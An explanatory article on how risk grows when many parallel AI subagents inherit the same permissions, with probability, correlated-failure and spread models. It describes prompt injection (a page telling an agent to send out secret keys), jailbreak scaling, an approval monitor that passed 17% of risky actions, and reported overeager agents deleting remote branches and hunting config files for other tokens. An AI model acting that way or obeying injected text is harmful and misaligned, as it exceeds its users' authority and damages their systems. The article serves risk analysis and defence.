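# How risk scales when many parallel subagents hold the same permissions

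## Subagents, permissions and four meanings of risk

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and change things in other systems. Many agents can also start other agents. The orchestrator is the agent or script that splits a task and starts agents to do the parts. Each agent it starts is a subagent, with its own context and tool calls. The fleet size, N, is the number of subagents working on one job or under one operator. Some products now support hundreds of subagents in one run, and the subagents in a fleet often hold the same tools, files and passwords. Whether risk grows in proportion to N, more slowly or faster depends on how the operator hands out access, what makes an agent fail, and which of four quantities "risk" refers to.

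### Why operators split work among subagents

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and passes back only a summary of what it did, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. The orchestrator can be a script instead of an agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts that loop over a list and start one subagent per item, for example to look for missing login checks in every file in a folder. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can similarly start one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents for *Harness Engineering* and found that nine could run subagents, one of them only through an extension.

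Splitting a task among parallel subagents saves time and can also make the work more reliable. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists three ways one long session tends to go wrong. The model may declare the job done early, say after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favor its own results when checking them. It also gradually loses details of the original goal, because the software keeps summarizing the session to make room, and a summary can leave out prohibitions. A subagent with a fresh context and one narrow job is less prone to these problems. Splitting the work this way divides the context but doesn't determine what each subagent is permitted to do.

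### How a subagent comes to hold permissions

A permission is whatever the surrounding system allows an agent to do, whether or not its task calls for it. Some permissions are settings of the agent product. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox sets technical limits, such as which files the agent can modify and whether its commands can use the network, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask a person. Other permissions are enforced outside the product. A code host or a database, for example, checks a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves a permission to another system. An agent's reach is everything its permissions let it read, change or destroy.

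Most subagents inherit their permissions from the session that started them. In Claude Code, a subagent receives the main session's tools, minus a short list, unless the user has written a narrower definition for it. It also inherits the session's permission mode. Anthropic notes that if the user has switched off approval prompts in the main session, the subagent runs without them too, even if its own definition file says otherwise. Codex likewise reapplies the choices a user has made during the session to each new subagent. Subagents started by a workflow script also run under the user's permission rules, and Anthropic advises users to approve the necessary tools in advance so that prompts do not interrupt a long run. However, a tool approved in the session's rules is approved for every subagent in the session, including those that never needed it.

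Other products differ in what a subagent inherits. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe passes on the parent's store of granted permissions. Hermes passes on the credentials for the model provider, but limits the subagent to tools the parent also has, except for six that it blocks. OpenCode passes on little more than the parent's prohibitions, but its subagents still have broad permissions because it allows nearly everything inside a project by default.

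A rule that a subagent may never hold more permissions than its parent prevents escalation, but it prevents little else when the parent holds every permission. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) tested whether three open-source frameworks also check what a subagent's role requires. In OpenClaw, a subagent received every tool except four for managing sessions, whatever its role, and could fall back on the parent's stored logins. Hermes and Agent Zero offered attackers fewer ways in, but neither enforced a match between a subagent's role and its tools.

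### Compromised agents, mistaken agents and agents that overstep

A prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives the user's request and a fetched web page as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of which part has authority. A page might tell the agent to send the project's secret keys to an outside address, and a compromised agent would do so using permissions it legitimately holds. An exposure occurs each time an agent reads material that could contain an injection.

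Delegation makes this harder to notice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction sits where the user's message would normally be, so any task looks authorized. The feature therefore checks each task when the orchestrator delegates it, while it is still clear that the orchestrator chose the task and the user didn't. It checks again when the subagent returns its results, because an initially harmless subagent may have read a prompt injection while working.

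Agents also do damage without any attacker. Anthropic calls it an honest mistake when an agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. It calls an agent "overeager" when the agent pursues the user's goal further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it began deleting branches on the remote server. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Such steps are unauthorized actions when the system permits them but the user has reserved or forbidden them. The remaining category is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, it did call some of Claude's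 actions misaligned, but added that the models were trying to solve their assigned exercises throughout.

The cause of failures affects how they add up. An attacker can put the same text where a whole fleet will read it, and can aim for the most harmful action within reach. Mistakes are not targeted in this way, but they can still occur in groups. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, points out that shared models, prompts or sources of evidence can make several agents behave alike. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures would.

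### The repository example and three ways to hand out access

Suppose an organization keeps N code repositories, each holding the files and history of one software project. An orchestrator starts one subagent per repository to update it. To do this job, each subagent reads outside web pages, such as the release notes of a library the project uses. Each job carries a 0.1% chance that something on those pages compromises the subagent. The 0.1% is a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not a measurement, and real rates differ with the model, the attacker, the defenses and the number of exposures in a job.

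The organization can give the fleet access to the repositories in three ways.

| Arrangement | What each subagent holds | Repositories one compromised subagent can change | Effect of revoking its credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential used by all | The same token as the rest, valid for all N repositories | N | Stops the whole fleet |
| Separate credentials, identical permissions | Its own token, valid for all N repositories | N | Stops one subagent |
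| Per-agent scoping | Its own token, valid for its own repository | 1 | Stops one subagent |

Replacing a shared token with separate credentials is worthwhile even if the permissions stay identical, because logs can then show which subagent made each change and an administrator can cut off one subagent without halting the others. It does not change what each subagent can reach. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports on a proposal from the US standards agency to treat agents as identifiable entities in a company's identity system instead of anonymous automation under shared credentials. Separate identities also make it possible to give subagents different permissions, because a code host cannot treat two subagents differently if both present the same token.

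*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that a subagent should have both an identity distinct from the parent agent's and access to only the tools, data and contacts that its delegated task needs. According to the paper, this is difficult because an orchestrator may choose tasks while the job is running. An administrator therefore cannot define every role beforehand, and some component has to compare each requested permission with the task when the request is made. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at every handoff and checking it again at each privileged action, since an approval given at the start may no longer hold after a delay or a change of context.

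Scoping has this effect only if it extends to the credential. A Claude Code user can limit a subagent to the command line and a few tools for reading and searching files, but if the command line has access to a token valid for all N repositories, the subagent can still reach all of them. An operator could also separate reading from writing. Anthropic describes a "quarantine" pattern in which agents that read untrusted public content may not take high-privilege actions, and other agents act on their findings. The repository example lacks this separation, since each subagent both reads the open web and edits code.

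### Four quantities that share one name

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish a failure mode, the mechanism by which a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes how likely the failure is and how severe its consequences are. For a fleet of subagents, "risk" in this sense can still refer to at least four different numbers.

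The chance of at least one failure is the probability that a run produces any compromised subagent. The expected number of failures is the average number of compromised subagents per run. Expected loss is the average damage per run, which in the repository example can be measured as the number of ruined repositories. The largest loss that can occur at once is the damage from the worst single event the arrangement allows, however unlikely.

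These numbers can grow at different rates. If a fleet doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 subagents, and they fail independently, the expected number of compromised subagents rises from 1 to 2. The chance of at least one rises only from about 63% to about 86%, because it cannot exceed 100%. If every compromised subagent destroys everything within its reach, the expected loss under per-agent scoping rises from 1 repository to 2. If each token is instead valid for all the repositories, the expected loss rises from about 632 to about 1,730. It more than doubles because the larger fleet is more likely to contain a compromised subagent, and that subagent can destroy more repositories. The most that one compromised subagent can destroy stays at one repository with scoping and rises from 1,000 to 2,000 without it.

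Scoping each subagent to its own repository limits the damage one subagent can do, but the largest possible loss also depends on how many subagents a single cause can affect. If they all read the same poisoned page, that could compromise all of them, and each would ruin its own repository.

Someone who asks whether a larger fleet is riskier may mean any of these numbers. A company that must report every breach will care most about the chance of at least one. A company that could recover from losing ten repositories, but not from losing all of them, should look at the worst case, even if the expected loss is small.

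### What each kind of evidence can contribute

A probability model can show how each of the four quantities changes with N, given inputs such as the failure rate, the degree of correlation and the reach of each agent. Those inputs have to come from outside the model. The arithmetic behind the 63% above is exact, but the rate it uses is invented.

Experiments can measure rates and vary one condition while holding the others fixed, but a failure observed in a group of agents may still have nothing to do with the group. Yang and colleagues call an effect "inherited" when it remains largely unchanged after the researcher removes the interaction between agents, and they ask for such comparisons before anyone claims a multi-agent effect. For fleet size, a natural comparison is a single agent that does the same N jobs one after another. If it fails as often as the fleet does, the number of jobs,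 rather than the number of agents, explains the failures.

Product documentation shows what a system allows and what it does by default, so it is the best available guide to reach. But it contains no failure rates and can go out of date within months. According to OpenAI's page, Codex starts subagents only on explicit request, but Barbaste and colleagues found a "proactive" delegation mode in source code from July 2026. Claude Code's auto mode began as an option, but the programmer Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that it would become the default for new sessions on most plans from August 14.

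Incident reports prove that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, and they often show which permission made it possible. They rarely include a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic had 52 real overeager actions on which to test its approval model, because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person to capture and label it. The approval model let 17% of them through. That figure describes the safeguard's performance on a small sample and does not measure how often agents overstep. The effect of fleet size is even harder to study from incidents. Every case in Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involved a single instance of Claude, so the cases cannot show what would have changed with a hundred instances.

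## Probability models of independent and correlated failure

In the repository example, a subagent fails when something it reads compromises it, and p is the chance that this happens during one job. The calculations below still use the invented value p = 0.1%.

### Independent failures

A subagent gets through its job safely with probability 1 − p. If failures are independent, the chance that two subagents both stay safe is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all N stay safe is (1 − p)^N. Every other outcome includes at least one failure, so:

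chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The expected number of failures is simpler. Each subagent adds p to the average count, so N of them add up to Np.

| Fleet size N | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 2 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

If each subagent fails independently with probability p, the expected number of failures grows linearly with the number of subagents, while the chance of at least one failure levels off. Adding a subagent to a group of N raises that chance by p(1 − p)^N, the probability that the new subagent fails and the others do not. With p = 0.001, the increase is 0.1 percentage points for the first subagent but only about 0.04 for the 1,001st. An operator who has to repair the damage still faces more work as subagents are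 added, because between 5,000 and 50,000 subagents the expected number of failures rises from 5 to 50, even though the chance of at least one barely changes.

For small fleets the two columns nearly agree, so people often use Np to approximate the chance of at least one failure. The approximation becomes inaccurate as Np approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and gets 1. That is the expected number of harmful outputs per day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

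The formula can also be used to find the failure rate needed to meet a target. To keep the chance of any failure in a fleet of 1,000 subagents below 1%, an operator would need p to be about 0.001%, a hundredth of the rate in the example.

### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose two organizations each run 1,000 subagents. In the first fleet, each subagent fails independently in 0.1% of its jobs. In the second, the only cause of failure is a shared one, which occurs once in 1,000 runs and makes every subagent fail. An individual subagent fails in 0.1% of its jobs in either fleet.

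| | Independent fleet | Fleet that fails together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per run | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| Failures in a run that has any | 1.6 on average | 1,000 |

In the fleet whose subagents fail independently, a run has no failures about 37% of the time, exactly one about 37% of the time, and three or more about 8% of the time. Ten or more failures occur in roughly one run in nine million. In the fleet whose subagents fail together, 999 runs out of 1,000 have no failures, and every subagent fails in the remaining one.

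Correlation changes the spread of outcomes but not the expected number of failures, provided that each subagent's failure probability p stays the same. This is because averages add whether or not the events are independent. In practice, p may change, because an attacker who learns that a thousand subagents all read one page has more reason to poison it than a page read by only one subagent.

If each failure ruins one repository, the independent fleet regularly needs a few repairs, while the fleet that fails together rarely needs any but can lose many repositories at once. (The comparison changes again if one failed subagent can damage many repositories.) The fleet that fails together is also much harder to judge from experience. Over 100 runs, the independent fleet would have about 100 failures, enough to estimate p reasonably well. The other fleet would have about a 90% chance of no failures,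 and its operator might then conclude that it was safe.

### Correlation and the effective number of agents

Most real fleets probably fall between fully independent and fully correlated failure. The usual measure is the correlation ρ (rho) between two subagents' failures, with each job scored 1 if the subagent fails and 0 if it doesn't. ρ is 0 if the subagents fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If both have failure rate p, the chance that one fails given that the other has failed is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.1, that chance is about 10%, compared with 0.1% if failures were independent, so even a small correlation can matter a great deal when failures are rare.

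The spread of the failure count follows from ρ. Each subagent's own record has variance p(1 − p), and each pair contributes an extra term in proportion to ρ. If every pair has the same correlation, the total is:

variance of the failure count = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of failures typically is from its average. For 1,000 subagents, it is about 1 failure if they fail independently and about 10 if ρ = 0.1. Doubling the number of independent subagents multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.4, so the count becomes more predictable relative to its average. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation doubles to about 20, so the count is hardly more predictable relative to its average than before.

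The same fact can be expressed as an effective number of agents, the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as that of N correlated ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, a fleet of 1,000 subagents has an effective number of 9.9. Adding subagents can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 10 here. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to copies of a language model that bet on the answers to questions. With a measured ρ of 0.70, ten copies count as about 1.4 independent forecasters.

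A low effective number limits how much error an orchestrator can cancel out by averaging or voting. The effective number applies to averages, so it cannot replace N in the formula for the probability of at least one failure. Putting 9.9 into that formula gives about 1%, but the true probability for a correlated fleet of 1,000 may be far higher, depending on what makes the subagents fail together.

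### The beta-factor model

Engineers who build nuclear plants, railways and other hazardous systems install spare pumps or sensors, expecting one to work if another breaks. A shared cause can disable all of them at once, so engineers have long had to model such failures. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guideline on modeling them to a US reactor safety study of 1975.

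The simplest model of common-cause failure, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, adds one number, β (beta), which is the share of a component's failures that come from common causes. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives vibration, contamination and poor maintenance as examples of these causes, and attributes the remaining failures to the component's own random failures. When the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails.

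For a fleet of subagents, the common cause might be a faulty instruction from the orchestrator, a bad model update or a page that all of them read. Suppose β is 10% and each subagent still fails in 0.1% of jobs overall. The common cause then strikes in 0.01% of runs and takes down all 1,000 subagents. In other runs, each subagent fails independently with a probability of about 0.09%. When p is small, ρ is almost equal to β, so the formulas above give the rest of this table for a fleet of 1,000:

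| Share of failures from the common cause (β) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure | Chance that the common cause takes down all 1,000 | Standard deviation | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63.2% | 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 62.9% | 0.001% | 3.3 | 91 |
| 10% | 1 | 59.4% | 0.01% | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 39.4% | 0.05% | 22.4 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 31.6 | 1 |

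If a common cause accounts for only one failure in a hundred, the chance that at least one subagent fails hardly changes. However, all the subagents will fail together in one run in 100,000, which would almost never happen if failures were independent. An operator who tracks only how often runs contain a failure would need a very long record to tell the top three rows of the table apart.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause affects every subagent. A poisoned page may compromise only some of the subagents that read it. More detailed engineering models give separate probabilities to events that disable two components, three components and so on, but estimating each probability requires data. Nuclear engineers can use decades of recorded failures, but a new fleet of subagents has no such record, so even β would be little more than a guess.

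### Why separately built programs fail together

The beta-factor model assumes an event that strikes the whole group. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that failures can be correlated without one. It studied systems that run N programs, written by separate teams to the same specification, and act on the majority answer. Designers hoped this would make software reliable because programs written independently would also fail independently.

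Eckhardt and Lee give every input x a number θ(x), the probability that a program chosen at random from all those that might have been written fails on it. θ is near 0 for easy inputs and higher for hard ones. On any fixed input, two randomly chosen programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail in use is the average of θ² over the inputs that arrive, which equals p² plus the variance of θ, where p is the average failure rate. If the two programs failed independently overall, that probability would be only p².

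Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence predicts two tails in 25% of tosses. The actual figure is 26%, because the condition that makes tails more likely does so for both coins. They prove that failures are independent only if θ is the same for essentially every input. Even very reliable programs can fail together if their failures are concentrated on the same few hard inputs. In the notation above, ρ is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p).

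Correlated failures can greatly increase the number of programs needed for a reliable majority vote. In one hypothetical example, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail, and a single program fails on 0.02% of inputs on average. Bringing the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. If an input causes more than half of all possible programs to fail, adding more voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The same arithmetic applies to an orchestrator that gives several subagents the same question and accepts the majority answer.

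Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies between inputs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports a 1984 test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and were told not to discuss the work. The researchers ran each version on a million randomly generated cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight versions failed at once.

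Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but fails when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They tested one fairly small problem and warn that the result may not extend to others. Still, the 27 students had different educations and habits. Subagents in a fleet often run the same model with similar instructions, so anyone who assumes that they fail independently needs evidence.

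### When the failure rate differs between inputs

Suppose that 1% of web pages carry an injection that compromises one in ten of the subagents that read it, and that all other pages are harmless. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but the probability distribution of the number of failures in a fleet of 1,000 now depends on whether the subagents read the same page or different ones.

Suppose 1,000 subagents each read a page, 1 page in 100 is poisoned, and a subagent that reads a poisoned page has a 10% chance of failing. If each subagent reads its own randomly chosen page, each has a 0.1% chance of failing, the failures are independent, and the chance of at least one failure is 63.2%. If they all read the same randomly chosen page, the chance of at least one failure is only about 1%, but when that page is poisoned, about 100 subagents fail together. The expected number of failures is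 1 in both cases.

In the shared-page case ρ is about 0.1, nearly the same as in the beta-factor fleet with β = 10%, where the chance of at least one failure was 59.4%. So two fleets can have the same size, average failure rate and correlation, and one can still be almost 60 times as likely as the other to have at least one failure. Calculating that chance requires knowing how failures cluster, which ρ alone does not show.

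The shared-page result is an instance of a general rule. For N greater than 1, the curve 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p increases, because failure is already nearly certain when p is high. When all N attempts face the same input and p varies between inputs, the average chance of at least one failure is therefore lower than the formula gives at the average p. It also rises more slowly as N grows, because inputs with a high p soon reach nearly 100% and further increases must come from inputs with a very low p.

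*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and in repeated attempts to jailbreak models into complying with 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the probability of at least one success in N attempts was 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. The average over a whole set usually approached 100% far more slowly, because a small group of items had extremely low values of p. Llama 3 8B was an exception. It complied with every harmful request within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of highly resistant requests slowed the average.

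The average has an exact formula if p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for large N the share of inputs with no success shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a). With a = 0.4 and b = 4, values the paper uses in a simulation, the average p is 9.1%. Ten attempts per input then succeed at least once on 41% of inputs, while the simple formula at the average p gives 61%. A hundred attempts succeed on 74%, while the simple formula gives more than 99.9%, and a thousand succeed on 89%. Feng and colleagues also tested the method on real jailbreak attacks, using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04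 for a simpler method.

When subagents read different pages, the danger comes from the rare inputs with a high p. If 1% of pages are poisoned and a company tests its subagents on 50 random pages before deploying them, there is a 61% chance that the test includes no poisoned pages and measures a failure rate of zero. A fleet that reads 1,000 pages will encounter about ten poisoned ones. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N would be correct here with the true average p, but a small test is likely to miss the few pages that determine that average.

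### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures at a large scale from tests that were too small to contain any. They start from the fact that a query can have a measurable chance of producing a harmful answer even if it has not yet produced one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and it plays the part of p for that query. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

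1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this total often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers need to predict how high those will be in a much larger set. They measure p for every query in the small test, keep the ten highest values, and convert each to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that these top scores should fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them. The researchers fit that line and extend it. From 1,000 queries they can observe the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and the line gives an estimate for the top 0.001%, the level that a set of 100,000 queries would be expected to reach once.

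The main test used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A method based on the ten highest values in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Its forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when forecasting for 90,000 queries from 900. The misses could be large, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 and predicted too little risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

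When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The error hardly grew as the target increased from 10,000 to 500,000 queries. Forecasts this inaccurate would be useless for setting an insurance premium, but they can still distinguish a failure a company should expect in its first week from one it may never see. They also found that the total chance could become high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability, because many small chances added up.

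These forecasts depend on two simplifications. First, to save computing time, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per topic, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and checked for a key term, and the forecasts remained accurate. Second, they drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real attackers change their wording when an attempt fails, and the researchers did not study how much less accurate that would make the forecasts.

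Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate p for whole answers with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected mathematically for the alteration. This let them estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that when another model reworded harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, the chance of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. A company that measures p on one version of a poisoned page may therefore learn little about the next version. Estimates over many versions were more useful. Probabilities from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well.

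Both studies dealt with single answers to single prompts, whereas a subagent may read dozens of pages and act on several of them in one job. The formula that Jones and colleagues use could cover this if each exposure had its own p, measured on a representative sample of what the subagents will read. The number of exposures would then matter more than the number of subagents. If a thousand subagents read the same page, that page still counts as one draw from the range of possible pages.

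## Models of shared access, spread and shared limits

The calculations so far counted failures. To turn them into losses, an operator also needs to know what each subagent can reach.

### How reach sets the growth of expected loss

The repository example again uses p = 0.1% and independent failures, with the worst-case assumption that a compromised subagent ruins everything it can reach. A repository survives a run only if none of the subagents with access to it fails. If k subagents have access, the chance of losing it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The expected number of repositories lost is the sum of these chances over all the repositories.

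With per-agent scoping, k is 1 for every repository, so the expected loss is pN. If every subagent can reach every repository, k is N, and:

expected loss = N(1 − (1 − p)^N)

This is close to pN² when pN is small. The table compares the two arrangements with a fleet whose subagents can each reach ten repositories, and with a fleet whose subagents all share one database worth as much as 100 repositories.

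| Fleet size N | Own repository only | Ten repositories each | All N repositories | One shared database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 632 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

With scoped access, a fleet ten times larger has ten times the expected loss. With full access, going from 10 to 100 subagents multiplies the expected loss by almost 100, because ten times as many subagents might fail and each can ruin ten times as many repositories. Once a failure somewhere in the fleet is nearly certain, almost every run loses every repository, so the expected loss can grow only as fast as the number of repositories.

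Expected loss grows with the square of N only when the assets grow with the fleet. For the shared database, it rises with N at first and then levels off at the value of the database, because a second compromised subagent has nothing left to destroy. The same happens when an organization owns a fixed 1,000 repositories and adds subagents with access to all of them. Its expected loss is 1,000 × (1 − (1 − p)^N), which is about 10 repositories with ten subagents and never more than 1,000.

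Access can be restricted without limiting each subagent to one repository. If each can reach ten repositories, the loss is ten times that of strict scoping at every fleet size, but it still grows in proportion to N. If each can instead reach a tenth of the repositories, however many there are, the loss again grows with the square of N, but with a smaller multiplier, and 1,000 subagents have an expected loss of about 95. A rule such as "each team's agents can reach that team's code" therefore works well only as long as the teams stay the same size.

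When every subagent has full access, correlation between failures lowers the expected loss. That loss is N times the chance of at least one failure, and correlation lowers this chance even though it leaves the expected number of failures unchanged. For 1,000 subagents, the expected loss falls from 632 to 594 if a common cause accounts for 10% of failures, and to 1 if the subagents only ever fail together. This doesn't justify making a fleet more uniform, because under scoping, uniformity raises the risk of losing everything at once.

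The assumption that a failed subagent ruins everything it can reach fits an attack better than an accident. A subagent that mistakenly deletes one repository does about the same damage whether it can reach one or a thousand, so a fleet that makes only such mistakes has an expected loss of about pN under either arrangement. Broad access still means the subagent could delete somebody else's repository, perhaps a more valuable one. Most real failures probably fall between these two cases, so the full-access column is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

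### When one compromised agent compromises others

So far each subagent has failed on its own account or through a shared cause. Agents that read one another's messages and files can also pass a failure on. If each compromised agent compromises R others on average, one initial failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. When R is below 1 the total is:

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

With R = 0.5, each initial failure grows to two failures on average, and with R = 0.9 it grows to ten. Outbreak sizes vary widely around these averages. If the number of agents that each one compromises follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of random, independent events), about 41% of outbreaks at R = 0.9 stop at the first agent, and the standard deviation of outbreak size is 30 agents. An operator could see several failures stop early before one spreads to dozens of agents.

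*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines R as the number of handoffs a compromised session makes before it recovers or is isolated, times the chance that a recipient adopts the harmful plan. If each compromised session hands work to four others, and each recipient has a 20% chance of adopting the plan, R is 0.8 and the expected total is five compromised sessions. If operators isolate each session in half the time, after two handoffs, R falls to 0.4 and the total to about 1.7. When R is just below the threshold of 1, cutting detection time by a given percentage reduces the total by a larger percentage.

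Above R = 1 the sum has no finite value, and only the size of the fleet limits the outbreak. In the simplest version, called uniform mixing, every compromised agent has the same chance β of compromising each of the others. (This β is not the share of common-cause failures in the beta-factor model.) R is then β(N − 1), so a larger fleet has a higher R even if no individual agent becomes easier to compromise. With β = 1%, R reaches 1 at N = 101.

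Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, analyze a model in which each infected computer tries once to infect each of its neighbors and then drops out. Under uniform mixing with R below 1, they prove that the expected total is at most 1/(1 − R) for each initial infection. With R above 1, a large outbreak reaches a share s of the population, where s is the positive solution of s = 1 − e^(−Rs). The chance that one initial infection starts such an outbreak is also s. For β = 1% this gives:

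| Fleet size N | R | Chance of a large outbreak | Share of the fleet it reaches | Expected total from one compromised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.5 | – | – | at most 2 |
| 91 | 0.9 | – | – | at most 10 |
| 151 | 1.5 | 58% | 58% | about 51 |
| 201 | 2 | 80% | 80% | about 128 |
| 301 | 3 | 94% | 94% | about 266 |

The results above the threshold are exact only for very large fleets. In a fleet of a few hundred, the change is more gradual but still steep enough to undo much of the benefit of scoping. A fleet of 201 subagents with p = 0.1% and one repository each would lose 0.2 repositories per run without spread. With spread, it would lose about 24, because an attacker who can pass instructions from one subagent to the next can use the permissions of all of them. Yang and colleagues draw the same distinction in their survey, noting that the impact of an attack depends on both which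 agents it reaches and the authority available through them.

### Do agents mix uniformly?

The dependence of R on N assumes that each added agent becomes a new contact for all the others. A message board or memory that the whole fleet reads comes close to this. If each agent instead exchanges messages with a fixed number of peers, R stays the same as the fleet grows. *AgentWorm* (2026) assumes five active contacts per agent in projecting the spread of a self-copying attack. It multiplies these by attack success rates of 40% to 84% per contact, which puts R between 2.0 and 4.2 at any fleet size. In its model, operators clean compromised agents, but those agents can be compromised again. If operators clean 5% of compromised agents in each cycle, about 95% of all agents are compromised at any time, even at the lowest success rate. By the same formula, cleaning half of them in each cycle would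 reduce that to about 37%.

In many fleets the subagents communicate only with the orchestrator, so the network is a star. Draief and colleagues show that a star has no threshold. With 1,000 subagents and β = 1%, a compromised orchestrator compromises ten subagents on average. If the attack starts in a subagent, the expected total is 1.1 agents, because the attack has to pass through the orchestrator to reach the others. Under uniform mixing with the same β, R would be 10 and nearly the whole fleet would be compromised. In a ring, where each computer has two neighbors, an outbreak stays small for any β below 1, however long the ring is.

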